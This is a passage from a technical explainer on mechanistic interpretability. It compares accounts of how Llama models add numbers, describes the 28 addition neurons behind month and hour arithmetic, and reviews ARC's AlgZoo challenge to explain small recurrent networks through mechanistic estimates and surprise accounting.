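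The rules were less helpful for predicting mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. Slightly more neurons had rules that applied to the prompts it got wrong, although the researchers had expected fewer rules to apply. On average, those neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was a little weaker.

Later work suggests that these neurons are used across different problem formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a common set of important neurons for equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run fixed over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. This shows that the neurons carry what the model needs for the answer,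 but not whether they compute it by rules or by rotation.

### Rules made from waves

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats the two accounts as opposing views, but they overlap considerably. Take a neuron whose preactivation is cos(2π(a − 2)/5):

| Remainder of a ÷ 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preactivation | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

If this neuron fires only above 0.5, it follows the rule "a leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5". Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B that matches this rule for both numbers. A wave of period 10 can similarly produce a rule about the last digit, and one of period 100 can produce a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark's description and Nikankin and colleagues' can both be true of the same neuron, because the first fits the neuron's input and the second classifies its output.

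A network can implement an algorithm as a whole even if each of its neurons follows a simple rule. In the small networks that learned modular addition, each neuron responds to an easily described set of numbers, and together the neurons add perfectly. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that seem to follow simple periodic rules but jointly write the sum onto circles.

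But not every rule fits the helix. For subtraction, one neuron in layer 29 of Llama 3 8B favors multiples of 8, such as 192, 288 and 384, and the helix has no circle of period 8. The most detailed evidence for the helix comes from GPT-J, while the most detailed evidence for the heuristics comes from Llama 3 8B. Both studies tested GPT-J, but under different conditions. It got 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right with an added instruction to output only a number, and 23% right on Nikankin and colleagues' bare prompts, with numbers up to 300.

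In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, which is more organization than the word "bag" suggests. In Llama 3 8B, they copied the activity of the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, intending to change only the last digit and get 573. Over 200 such pairs, this produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. None of these sums involved carrying. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to at least one group, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

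### What would separate them

The most direct test of the two descriptions would be to replace the activity of the same neurons, on the same prompts, first with what the rules predict and then with what the waves predict, and compare the resulting answers with the model's own. The test should include problems the model gets wrong, because both teams limited their patching experiments to problems it solves, and those experiments cannot show whether either description reproduces its errors.

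Tests on longer numbers might also help distinguish heuristics from a general procedure for addition, which should extend to such numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that a model's representation of numbers modulo 10 can improve while the model's accuracy still collapses on sums with more digits. Heuristics could explain this collapse, but so could a clock whose largest circle has period 100, since it would also need something more to handle longer numbers. According to the paper, its tests do not fully separate a failure to represent long numbers from a failure to add them.

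*Close enough?* (2026) reports that Štefánik and colleagues could predict the accuracy of a model's arithmetic from how closely its representation of the answer follows sine waves. This supports the view that the waves matter, but it does not favor the clock over the heuristics, because if the heuristics are made from waves, distorted waves would disrupt them too.

The answer may also depend on the model. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) searched for directions in a model's state that control its answer, so that swapping the values along them between two runs swaps the answers. They ranked these directions by how closely each aligns with waves. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the 11 most wave-like of 16 directions produced about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma 4 12B, swapping the top 11 of 22 produced only about 23%. Swapping the other 11 produced about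 7%, and the full effect appeared only when all 22 were swapped together.

Eleven directions are a larger share of 16 than of 22, which may explain some of the difference. But changing the waves directly also worked much better in Llama. It made the intended number the top prediction in 52% of cases in Llama and about 5% in Gemma, which is close to chance. Gemma's states do contain periodic patterns, so a researcher who looked only at those patterns would have expected the two models to behave alike.

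## Twenty-eight addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

If you ask Llama 3.1 8B which month comes six months after August, it answers February. Feucht and colleagues found that it adds 6 and 8 to make 14, then converts 14 into a month. Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons of a single layer, which are also used to add weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark had fitted a helix to this model's representations of numbers but had not found the step that adds the numbers. These neurons are a good candidate for that step.

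The model stores the months on a circle, with December next to January, but its mistakes suggest that it doesn't use the more direct method of moving six places around that circle. If January counts as 1 and December as 12, the model is always right when the sum is 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum is larger. Moving around the circle should not get harder past December, because the step from December to January is like any other.

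### Finding where the sum appears

The researchers located the calculation with distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching. It copies only the part of an internal state that lies along a few learned directions.

Suppose the model is working on "two months after April", and the researchers copy part of its state from a run on "six months after October". The correct result depends on what that part contains:

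- If it contains the starting month, the model should now answer December, two months after October.
- If it contains the number of months to add, the model should answer October, six months after April.
- If it contains the finished answer, the model should answer April, six months after October.

The training adjusts the directions until the model gives the expected answer as often as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers did this separately for each task, at the last token of the prompt. They found a sharp change at the MLP of layer 18. Just before it, they could swap the two inputs separately, and just after it, they could swap the answer. The table gives the share of new pairs of prompts on which the swap worked:

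| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Amount added, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Addition | 62% | 64% | 97% |

Each swap used at most 16 of 4,096 directions. The scores for months are slightly inflated because the search used only prompts that the model answers correctly. The researchers drew 4,096 pairs from about 188 such prompts, so the test pairs were mostly new combinations of prompts already used in the search.

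### Moving a sum from one task to another

The search shows that something like an answer appears at layer 18, but not whether it is a month or a number. To find out, the researchers copied the answer directions between tasks. When they copied them from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Across all month prompts, it output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never output a month.

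This is strong evidence against the circle of months. March can come from a sum of 3 or 15, which would be the same point on that circle, but after the swap the model output 3 in one case and 15 in the other. The circle for the answer appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

Copying in the other direction also worked. When the state from "6 + 8 =" was copied into a month prompt, the model answered February. Across all such swaps, it was about as accurate as it normally is on months. For weekdays and hours, it gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time.

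Many of the model's mistakes on month prompts come after the addition. For example, the model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but a swap into an addition prompt gives the correct sum, 30. For the month prompts that the model gets wrong, this happened in 63% of swaps.

Weekdays fit less well, because the swapped sums were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. When Feucht and colleagues later changed the sums directly, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0. The two numberings are compatible if only the last digit matters, because Saturday is 10 when Monday is 5. But that does not explain why the model would number the days this way, and the researchers say they do not understand it.

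### Reading and changing the circles

The next question was how layer 18 represents 14. For every period T from 1 to 150, the researchers trained two linear probes on ordinary sums. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the values in the model's state, and here the weights were chosen to make the two results match

sin(2π(a + b)/T) and cos(2π(a + b)/T)

Together the two values give a position on a circle of period T. The fits were clearly better at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 than at neighboring periods. The tests of the helix did not include this comparison. At longer periods, the good fits were spread over a wide range. The researchers kept periods of 50 and 100, partly because these suit base-10 numbers.

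They then used the probes to change the sum. For example, to make the model treat "four months after March" as a sum of 6 instead of 7, they moved the state to the position of 6 on every circle that mattered for the task and expected the answer June. The probes had been trained only on addition, but these edits also worked on average for months, weekdays and hours, which would be hard to explain if the circles were just a by-product.

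But it worked well only when the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the interpretability company behind the research, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Even at that size, the results varied by prompt. The researchers could change the answer for seven months after January to most target months, but they mostly could not do this for three months after January.

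In the earlier swaps for months, copying eight trained directions at their natural size was enough to change the answer 85% of the time, while changing five circles, which takes up to ten directions, was not. So the state after layer 18 probably carries information about the sum that the circles miss. The probes' directions may also be good for reading the sum but not for writing it. Either way, the steering shows that the circles can control the answer, but not that they normally determine it by themselves.

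### How the researchers chose 28 neurons

In Llama's gated MLPs, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the incoming state h, passes one of them through SiLU (a smoothed ReLU) and multiplies the results:

activity = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

The neuron then adds its output vector d, multiplied by this activity, to the state. The researchers wanted neurons whose output vectors point along the answer directions, so they calculated

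ω = (length of the part of d that lies along the answer directions) / (length of d)

A random vector would score about 0.06 for addition, because 16 directions out of 4,096 contain 0.4% of its squared length on average. Most neurons in the layer had low scores, but 28 of them, about 0.2%, scored above 0.4. The same threshold selected 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these were among the 28.

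The researchers picked the 0.4 cutoff by eye, so the count of 28 is arbitrary. A score of 0.4 means only 16% of the vector's squared length lies along the answer directions, and some of these neurons may have other effects.

When the researchers averaged each neuron's activity over prompts with the same sum, the averages rose and fell with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron's output vector also pointed along the circle with the same period as its activity. The two periods could have differed, because a neuron's activity depends on what it reads, while its output vector determines what it writes. This match plays a similar role to the matching input and output frequencies in small networks.

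### Adding 18 and 4

One of the paper's examples is "four hours after 18:00". Each group of neurons has to solve a small problem of its own, which is to add the two numbers' remainders after division by its period:

| Period | Remainder of 18 | Remainder of 4 | Remainder of the sum | Angle on the circle | Other numbers at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° | every even number |
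| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 27 … |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 72° | 2, 12, 32, 42 … |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 36° | 2, 42, 62 … |
| 50 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 158° | 72, 122 … |
| 100 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 79° | 122 … |

Solving each of these problems takes several neurons. On the circle of period 5, for example, each of six neurons contributes an arrow. The neuron's output vector sets the arrow's direction, and its activity sets the length, with a negative activity reversing the arrow. The sum of the six arrows points roughly toward 144°. If the starting hour is one hour later, the activities change so that the sum turns by about a fifth of a circle.

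The first four groups all pointed in the right direction for this prompt, but the neurons with periods of 50 and 100 were almost inactive. That leaves a gap. If we score each possible answer by how close it is to 22 on the first four circles, and weight the circles equally, we get:

| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
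| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 21 or 23 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.07 |

The four circles rule out 12:00 and 23:00 but cannot distinguish 22:00 from 02:00. Something else must supply the rough size of the answer, perhaps the inactive groups' weak contributions, information that bypasses this MLP, or a later layer.

The table also shows why the model has a circle for odd and even numbers even though the larger circles already contain that information. Without this period-2 circle, the right answer's margin over its neighbors would be only 0.93 instead of 2.93. Switching off the two neurons with period 2 did shift probability from the right month to the months on either side.

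A similar calculation explains the extra 100 in some of the swapped sums. All six periods divide evenly into 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle. The helix includes a straight line that distinguishes such numbers, but these neurons have no equivalent. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds digit when it works with months or hours, so the addition prompt would lack that information.

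### The multiplication step

The clock algorithm has to multiply a wave in a by a wave in b, and gating offers a simple way to do this.

On the hours task, one of the neurons with period 5 has a first weighted sum (the gate) that is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00. Its second weighted sum is high when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The product is large only when both conditions hold, and the two inputs then add up to a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between the two weighted sums in this way for hours.

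If both weighted sums were exact waves, their product would also contain an unwanted wave in a − b, which the neurons in a group would have to cancel between them, as in the small networks. The researchers did not fit such waves to the neurons or measure how well the unwanted waves cancel. On ordinary addition prompts, both weighted sums in all 28 neurons respond to both numbers. The search for directions also separated the two numbers poorly on these prompts, with success rates of only 62% and 64%. The evidence for multiplication is therefore clearer for hours, months and weekdays than for plain addition.

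### What removing and keeping the neurons shows

The researchers tested the 28 neurons by setting their activity to zero, then by setting the activity of every other neuron in layer 18's MLP to zero instead. They also tried reversing the sign of the 28 neurons' activity. The table gives the model's accuracy, with amounts of up to one full cycle for months, weekdays and hours:

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept in this layer | The 28 removed | Signs reversed | Guessing |
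|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |

The fall from 95% to 24% shows that the model needs these neurons for most sums. Removing 28 neurons chosen at random from the layer would probably not do this much damage, since removing all the others lowers accuracy by only 8 percentage points. But 24% is almost fifty times the rate for guessing, and the model still gets half of the hours right, so other parts of the network must do some of the addition or at least narrow down the answer.

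Reversing the signs did more damage than removing the neurons. The account with circles predicts this, since reversal makes every arrow point to the opposite side of its circle, so the group supports wrong answers instead of contributing nothing.

The 86% was measured with all the attention heads and the other 31 MLPs working normally. Earlier components identified the numbers and brought them to the last token, and later ones turned the result into a word or a number. The 86% therefore does not mean that 0.2% of a layer can add on its own.

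The 86% does show that the rest of this one MLP is rarely needed. To say how much of the MLP's contribution comes from the 28 neurons, we would also need the accuracy with the whole MLP switched off, which the paper's tables don't include. If that accuracy were the same as with only the 28 neurons removed, they would supply 62 of the 70 percentage points that the MLP adds for addition, or 88%. For hours, the share would be only about 70%.

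With only the 28 neurons, most errors came from sums in which both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues think that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. This is plausible because the circles with short periods carry no information about the size of a number. A simple check would be to lower the threshold and see whether the missing accuracy returns and whether the added neurons have long periods.

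The wording of the question matters too. For a question about a flight that leaves in a certain number of hours, the unchanged model was right 39% of the time. It scored 20% with only the 28 neurons and 23% without them, so here they were worth less than the rest of the layer. On some other prompts the model did better with only the 28. Over all 288 month prompts, with amounts of up to 24 months, its accuracy rose from 65% to 71%. (The paper labels this row as 13 to 24 months, but its percentages give whole numbers of prompts only for the full set.)

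Unlike the substitution tests on small networks, none of these experiments replaced the neurons' activity with a formula. The 28 neurons kept all their activity, including any part that isn't periodic. The percentages measure how much the neurons matter, while the evidence for describing them as waves comes from the averages and the probes. An average over all prompts with the same sum can look like a clean wave even if the neuron responds quite differently to 10 + 12 and 18 + 4.

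### From 14 back to February

The account covers the computation only up to the sum. Feucht and colleagues did not analyze how later layers turn 14 into February, which is not simple for a model that works in base 10. Sums of 2, 14 and 26 all mean February, but on the circle of period 10 they are at 2, 4 and 6. For weekdays, the cycle of 7 has no common factor with any of the six periods.

The missing step matters because the model often fails there. Its accuracy on months is 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 13 to 24, and 31% for larger sums. Someone who knew only what the 28 neurons do could usually predict the sum but would not know which month the model will name.

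The mechanism may also be specific to this model. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* looked for similar information in a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, after training it further on arithmetic. A probe could read the last digit of each input from the model's state at the answer, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent from that state.

### Could this work for other neurons?

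If 28 neurons account for most of what one MLP does in addition, researchers might be able to describe a whole model neuron by neuron. For years most of them thought this wouldn't work, because many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, so they trained sparse autoencoders to find cleaner units. Several recent results suggest that neurons are easier to work with than they thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of an autoencoder's features.

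The boldest claim comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), which estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing.

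In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute rather than what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and it adds "John" in both cases.

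But a neuron can have one main job without having a simple formula. The addition neurons can have one because their inputs are numbers, so a researcher can plot their responses against those numbers. There is no such axis for the "John" neuron. "Adds John where the context calls for it" describes its job well but doesn't specify how active the neuron will be on a given sentence.

A simple formula can also describe a neuron that doesn't seem to have one job. One of the addition neurons with period 10 responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. The sums are 13, 13 and 33, which all end in 3, though the examples might look unrelated in a list of text excerpts.

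Descriptions in words can still be tested by a kind of substitution. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave another model a short description of a neuron and asked it to predict the neuron's activity token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, substituting these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. That is a respectable result for a sentence or two of English, but it is well short of the small networks, where formulas could replace every neuron with almost no loss of accuracy. It also applies to only one neuron at a time. If researchers replaced thousands at once, the errors could build up from layer to layer.

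The number of neurons is the other obstacle. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92% of activity in their model's specialized MLPs raised its loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

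Formulas could probably also describe neurons in other tasks that have a natural scale, such as those involving dates, quantities or positions in a text. For most other neurons, the best available description may be a sentence, which researchers would have to judge by how well it predicts the neuron's activity.

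## Very small recurrent networks and the demand for full understanding

A large language model has so many neurons that any account of a few dozen can only be partial. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, released a collection of much smaller trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights, and challenged other researchers to explain them. ARC's researchers report in *AlgZoo* that the largest network they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but did not succeed.

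The collection covers four simple tasks. ARC has spent by far the most time on one of them, finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 1.0, 0.4, 2.0, 0.7, the answer is "first".

The networks for this task are recurrent, which means that they read the sequence one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. Between steps, a network keeps only its state, which is one value per neuron and starts at zero. Each new number x updates the state:

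new state = ReLU(W × old state + u × x)

Here u contains one weight per neuron, and W contains one weight for every connection from one neuron to another or to itself. After the network reads the last number, a third set of weights turns the state into one logit for each position. The inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

### Ten weights

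The smallest network that ARC describes has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC worked out a version with simple weights that is always right:

neuron 1 ← ReLU(−neuron 1 + neuron 2 + x)

neuron 2 ← ReLU(neuron 1 − neuron 2 − x)

If the numbers are 0.5 and 2, the neurons hold 0.5 and 0 after the first number and 1.5 and 0 after the second. For any two numbers x₀ and x₁, the neurons' final values are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so whichever neuron is active shows which number is smaller.

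The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights. If x₀ is positive, its neurons end up holding ReLU(x₁ − ax₀) and ReLU(cx₀ − x₁), where a is at most 1 and c is at least 1. Let Δ be the logit for the second position minus the logit for the first. It equals Q times neuron 2 minus P times neuron 1, where P and Q are positive, and it should be positive when x₁ is the smaller number. Which neurons fire depends on x₁:

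| Second number x₁ | Neurons that fire | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Below ax₀ | 2 | Q(cx₀ − x₁) |
| Between ax₀ and cx₀ | both | (Pa + Qc)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ |
| Above cx₀ | 1 | P(ax₀ − x₁) |

The output is therefore piecewise linear, with a different weighted sum of the two numbers in each region. A negative x₀ gives three more regions that work in the same way. Δ always has the right sign in the first and last rows, so the network can go wrong only in the middle row, where the numbers are fairly close. There it switches answers when x₁/x₀ equals (Pa + Qc)/(P + Q), which should be exactly 1. Training brought this ratio to within about 1 part in 2,048.

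This is enough to predict the error rate. Each pair of inputs is a point in the plane, and every direction from the center is equally likely. The network is wrong in two thin wedges between the line where it switches answers and the line where the two inputs are equal. Because the ratio is off by 1/2,048, each wedge is about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. Together the wedges cover about 2/4,096 of a radian out of the 2π radians in a full circle, or about 1 part in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

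### Error against computing cost

ARC calls a figure like this a mechanistic estimate, because it follows from the network's structure rather than from a sample of its answers. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Someone who relies on sampling would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. Someone making a mechanistic estimate may count those hundred inputs, but cannot assume that the network also outputs 1 on the others unless something in the weights makes it do so. The distinction is not always clear, and one ARC researcher admits that the organization has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

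ARC's first way to grade an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling at the same computing cost. If a network's accuracy is q, the typical error after N random inputs is √(q(1 − q)/N). For the network with 432 weights, which is 95.3% accurate and needs about 2,900 multiplications per sequence, sampling gives:

| Random sequences | Multiplications | Typical error in percentage points |
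|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290,000 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 29 million | 0.21 |
| 1 million | 2.9 billion | 0.02 |

ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling at every budget, given suitable advice about the network's structure. This is easy for the smallest network, because the calculation above takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to find a few errors.

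A single estimate can be close by luck, or because the advice could contain the answer. ARC therefore proposes adding enough random noise to a network's weights to change its accuracy noticeably, and averaging the estimate's squared error over many noisy versions.

### Counting surprise

The second way is surprise accounting, which ARC introduced in 2024 in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It measures how much of a coincidence a network's behavior still seems once someone has explained it. The unit is the bit, the surprise of calling one coin toss correctly. The total has two parts:

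total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which turns out to output TRUE for all 256 combinations.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| The last gate is an OR, and one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

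An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE carries 0.42 bits of surprise. The last explanation requires 22 matches between the two halves, at one bit each. Given those matches, nothing is left to explain, because a statement or its negation is always true.

An explanation is good enough when its total in bits is no higher than the bits of optimization that produced the behavior. By this standard, a lookup table can be a full explanation if no better one exists, such as when a network has memorized unrelated facts.

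For the network with ten weights, ARC counts 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1.
- 4 bits for which number has the larger coefficient in each of the four regions where one neuron fires.
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the two coefficients in the other two regions, at 11 bits each, since 2¹¹ is 2,048.

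Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation is practically exact. ARC considers it plausible that training needed about 40 bits of optimization to get the weights this close, and concludes that it fully understands the network. But ARC did not measure the optimization, and the count is debatable. The table above shows that the four comparisons in the second item follow from the sizes of the weights in the first, so 36 bits might be enough. The difference hardly matters for ten weights, but a larger explanation would involve many more choices about what to count.

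The two parts of the total correspond to the length of a compact proof and the tightness of its bound, but ARC allows unexplained errors to be treated as typical noise, while a proof must assume the worst case. ARC says this brought its estimate for the networks that find the largest of four numbers much closer to their true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

### Thirty-two weights

The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Going through its regions one by one would no longer count as a good explanation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work, so that one calculation could cover several cases.

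The analysis produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. Both roughly match the accuracy measured by sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller network. The researchers also used the analysis to build an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

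### Formulas for five neurons out of sixteen

The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. ARC had to look for neurons with recognizable jobs, much as researchers do in larger models. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14, and after rescaling, their weights are close to 0, 1 or −1:

neuron 2 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

neuron 4 ← ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

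Suppose that neurons 2 and 4 add up to m, the largest number so far. When x arrives, neuron 2 becomes m, and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − m), the amount by which x exceeds m, or zero if it doesn't. Since ReLU(x − m) equals max(x, m) − m, the two neurons now add up to max(x, m), the largest number including x. The same argument applies at every step. Because the state starts at zero, the stored maximum can never fall below zero.

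Three more neurons build on this pair:

neuron 7 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x)

neuron 6 ← ReLU(neuron 2 − x)

neuron 1 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − x)

If the weights were exactly 0, 1 and −1, the neurons would hold these values after t numbers, of which x_{t−1} is the latest:

| Neuron | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | max(0, x₀, …, x_{t−2}) | The largest number before the latest |
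| 4 | max(0, x₀, …, x_{t−1}) − max(0, x₀, …, x_{t−2}) | How far the latest exceeds it |
| 7 | max(0, x₀, …, x_{t−1}) − x_{t−1} | How far the latest is below the largest |
| 6 | max(0, x₀, …, x_{t−3}, x_{t−1}) − x_{t−1} | The same, ignoring the second-latest number |
| 1 | max(0, x₀, …, x_{t−4}, x_{t−2}, x_{t−1}) − x_{t−1} | The same, ignoring the third-latest number |

Here is what the idealized neurons do with the sequence from the start of this section:

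| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Adding the latest number, 0.7, back to neurons 7 and 6 at the end gives 2.0, the largest number overall, and 1.0, the largest when the third number is ignored. Ignoring the third number lowers the maximum, so the third number is the largest and 1.0 is the second-largest.

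A complete set of such maxima, each ignoring a different position, gives the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest. It does not generally give the position of the second-largest, so the network needs something more to answer. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten maxima and uses them to get 99% of sequences right.

### Why ARC calls the explanation incomplete

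The formulas cover five neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections with no apparent simple rule. The handmade network doesn't explain the remaining neurons either. It has 22 neurons and 726 weights, so the trained network is too small to contain a neuron-for-neuron copy of it, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones.

The handmade network also makes fewer mistakes than the trained network, getting about 1 sequence in 100 wrong compared with nearly 5 in 100. Like the rebuilt networks that added better than the originals, it does not explain the original's mistakes.

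Small inaccuracies in the formulas could matter a lot. In about 4% of random sequences of ten numbers, the second-largest number is within 0.01 of the number ranked just above or below it. A small error in a neuron's value could change the answer in many of these cases. ARC did not work out how large the approximation errors are, but notes that they are larger for neurons with more complicated formulas.

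ARC calls the explanation incomplete mainly because nobody could calculate the network's 95.3% accuracy from it. ARC's challenge is to find a mechanistic method that estimates this accuracy as well as sampling does using the same amount of compute. ARC would consider that a major research breakthrough, and full understanding, as judged by surprise accounting, would be even harder to achieve.

### Attempts to meet the challenge

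Two readers reported progress in the online discussion of *AlgZoo*. One approximated the input that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the rest of the network as

α × (largest number so far) + β × (second-largest so far, or 0 if it is negative)

where α and β depend on the neuron and on how long ago the largest number appeared. This includes ARC's formulas as special cases, because ignoring a number only changes the maximum if that number was the largest, and then the second-largest takes its place. It also covers neuron 8, for which ARC gave no formula. The fit had an R² of 0.992, or about 0.95 for some subsets.

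Even an R² of 0.992 leaves a typical error of about 9% of the spread in the values, far too large to settle near-ties. The reader also said the description was far from complete by ARC's standards. It left ten neurons unexamined and did not explain how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

Martin Keane focused on that position. In Keane's account, the state moves along a spiral with each step, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A shift about a quarter as large depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy.

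Keane also found that the network's accuracy rises to 100% when every input except the two largest is set to zero, which means that its mistakes depend on the eight smaller numbers.

Another participant asked whether Keane could turn the account into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, which would require deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane responded with a method for working out which neurons are active after each large input. Once these are known, the remaining steps reduce to a single matrix for each pair of positions. But the published calculation includes only the two largest numbers. The network makes no mistakes on such inputs, so the calculation cannot predict an error rate of 4.7%.

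A reader commenting on Christiano (2026), *Returning to ARC*, made the bolder claim that a tool called ATLAS had calculated the network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, exactly the figure from random sampling. This agreement is suspicious because, even with a million random sequences, an independent calculation would match the sampled figure to six decimal places only about once in 500 tries. The tool may well have sorted the errors in the sample into categories and added them up again, which would not be a mechanistic estimate. The code is private, and the comment includes neither the amount of compute used nor results for noisy versions of the network, so the claim as it stands does not meet the challenge.

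In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone" and that ARC could not yet do it.

ARC's own progress in 2026 was on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that tracks averages, variances and more complicated statistics from layer to layer without running the network on any input. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations. But ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method relies on the weights being random, because statistics it ignores can become important during training.

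Even random networks are still difficult when they are deep. ARC ran a public contest on networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. In the first phase, the most accurate entries still relied on well-chosen samples, according to the contestant jamesrahenry in *predicting a network without running*. One team estimated that a perfect version of the standard formula method would have come about fifth.

Recurrent networks add another difficulty because they use the same weights at every step, which allows patterns to build up. ARC expected even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs.

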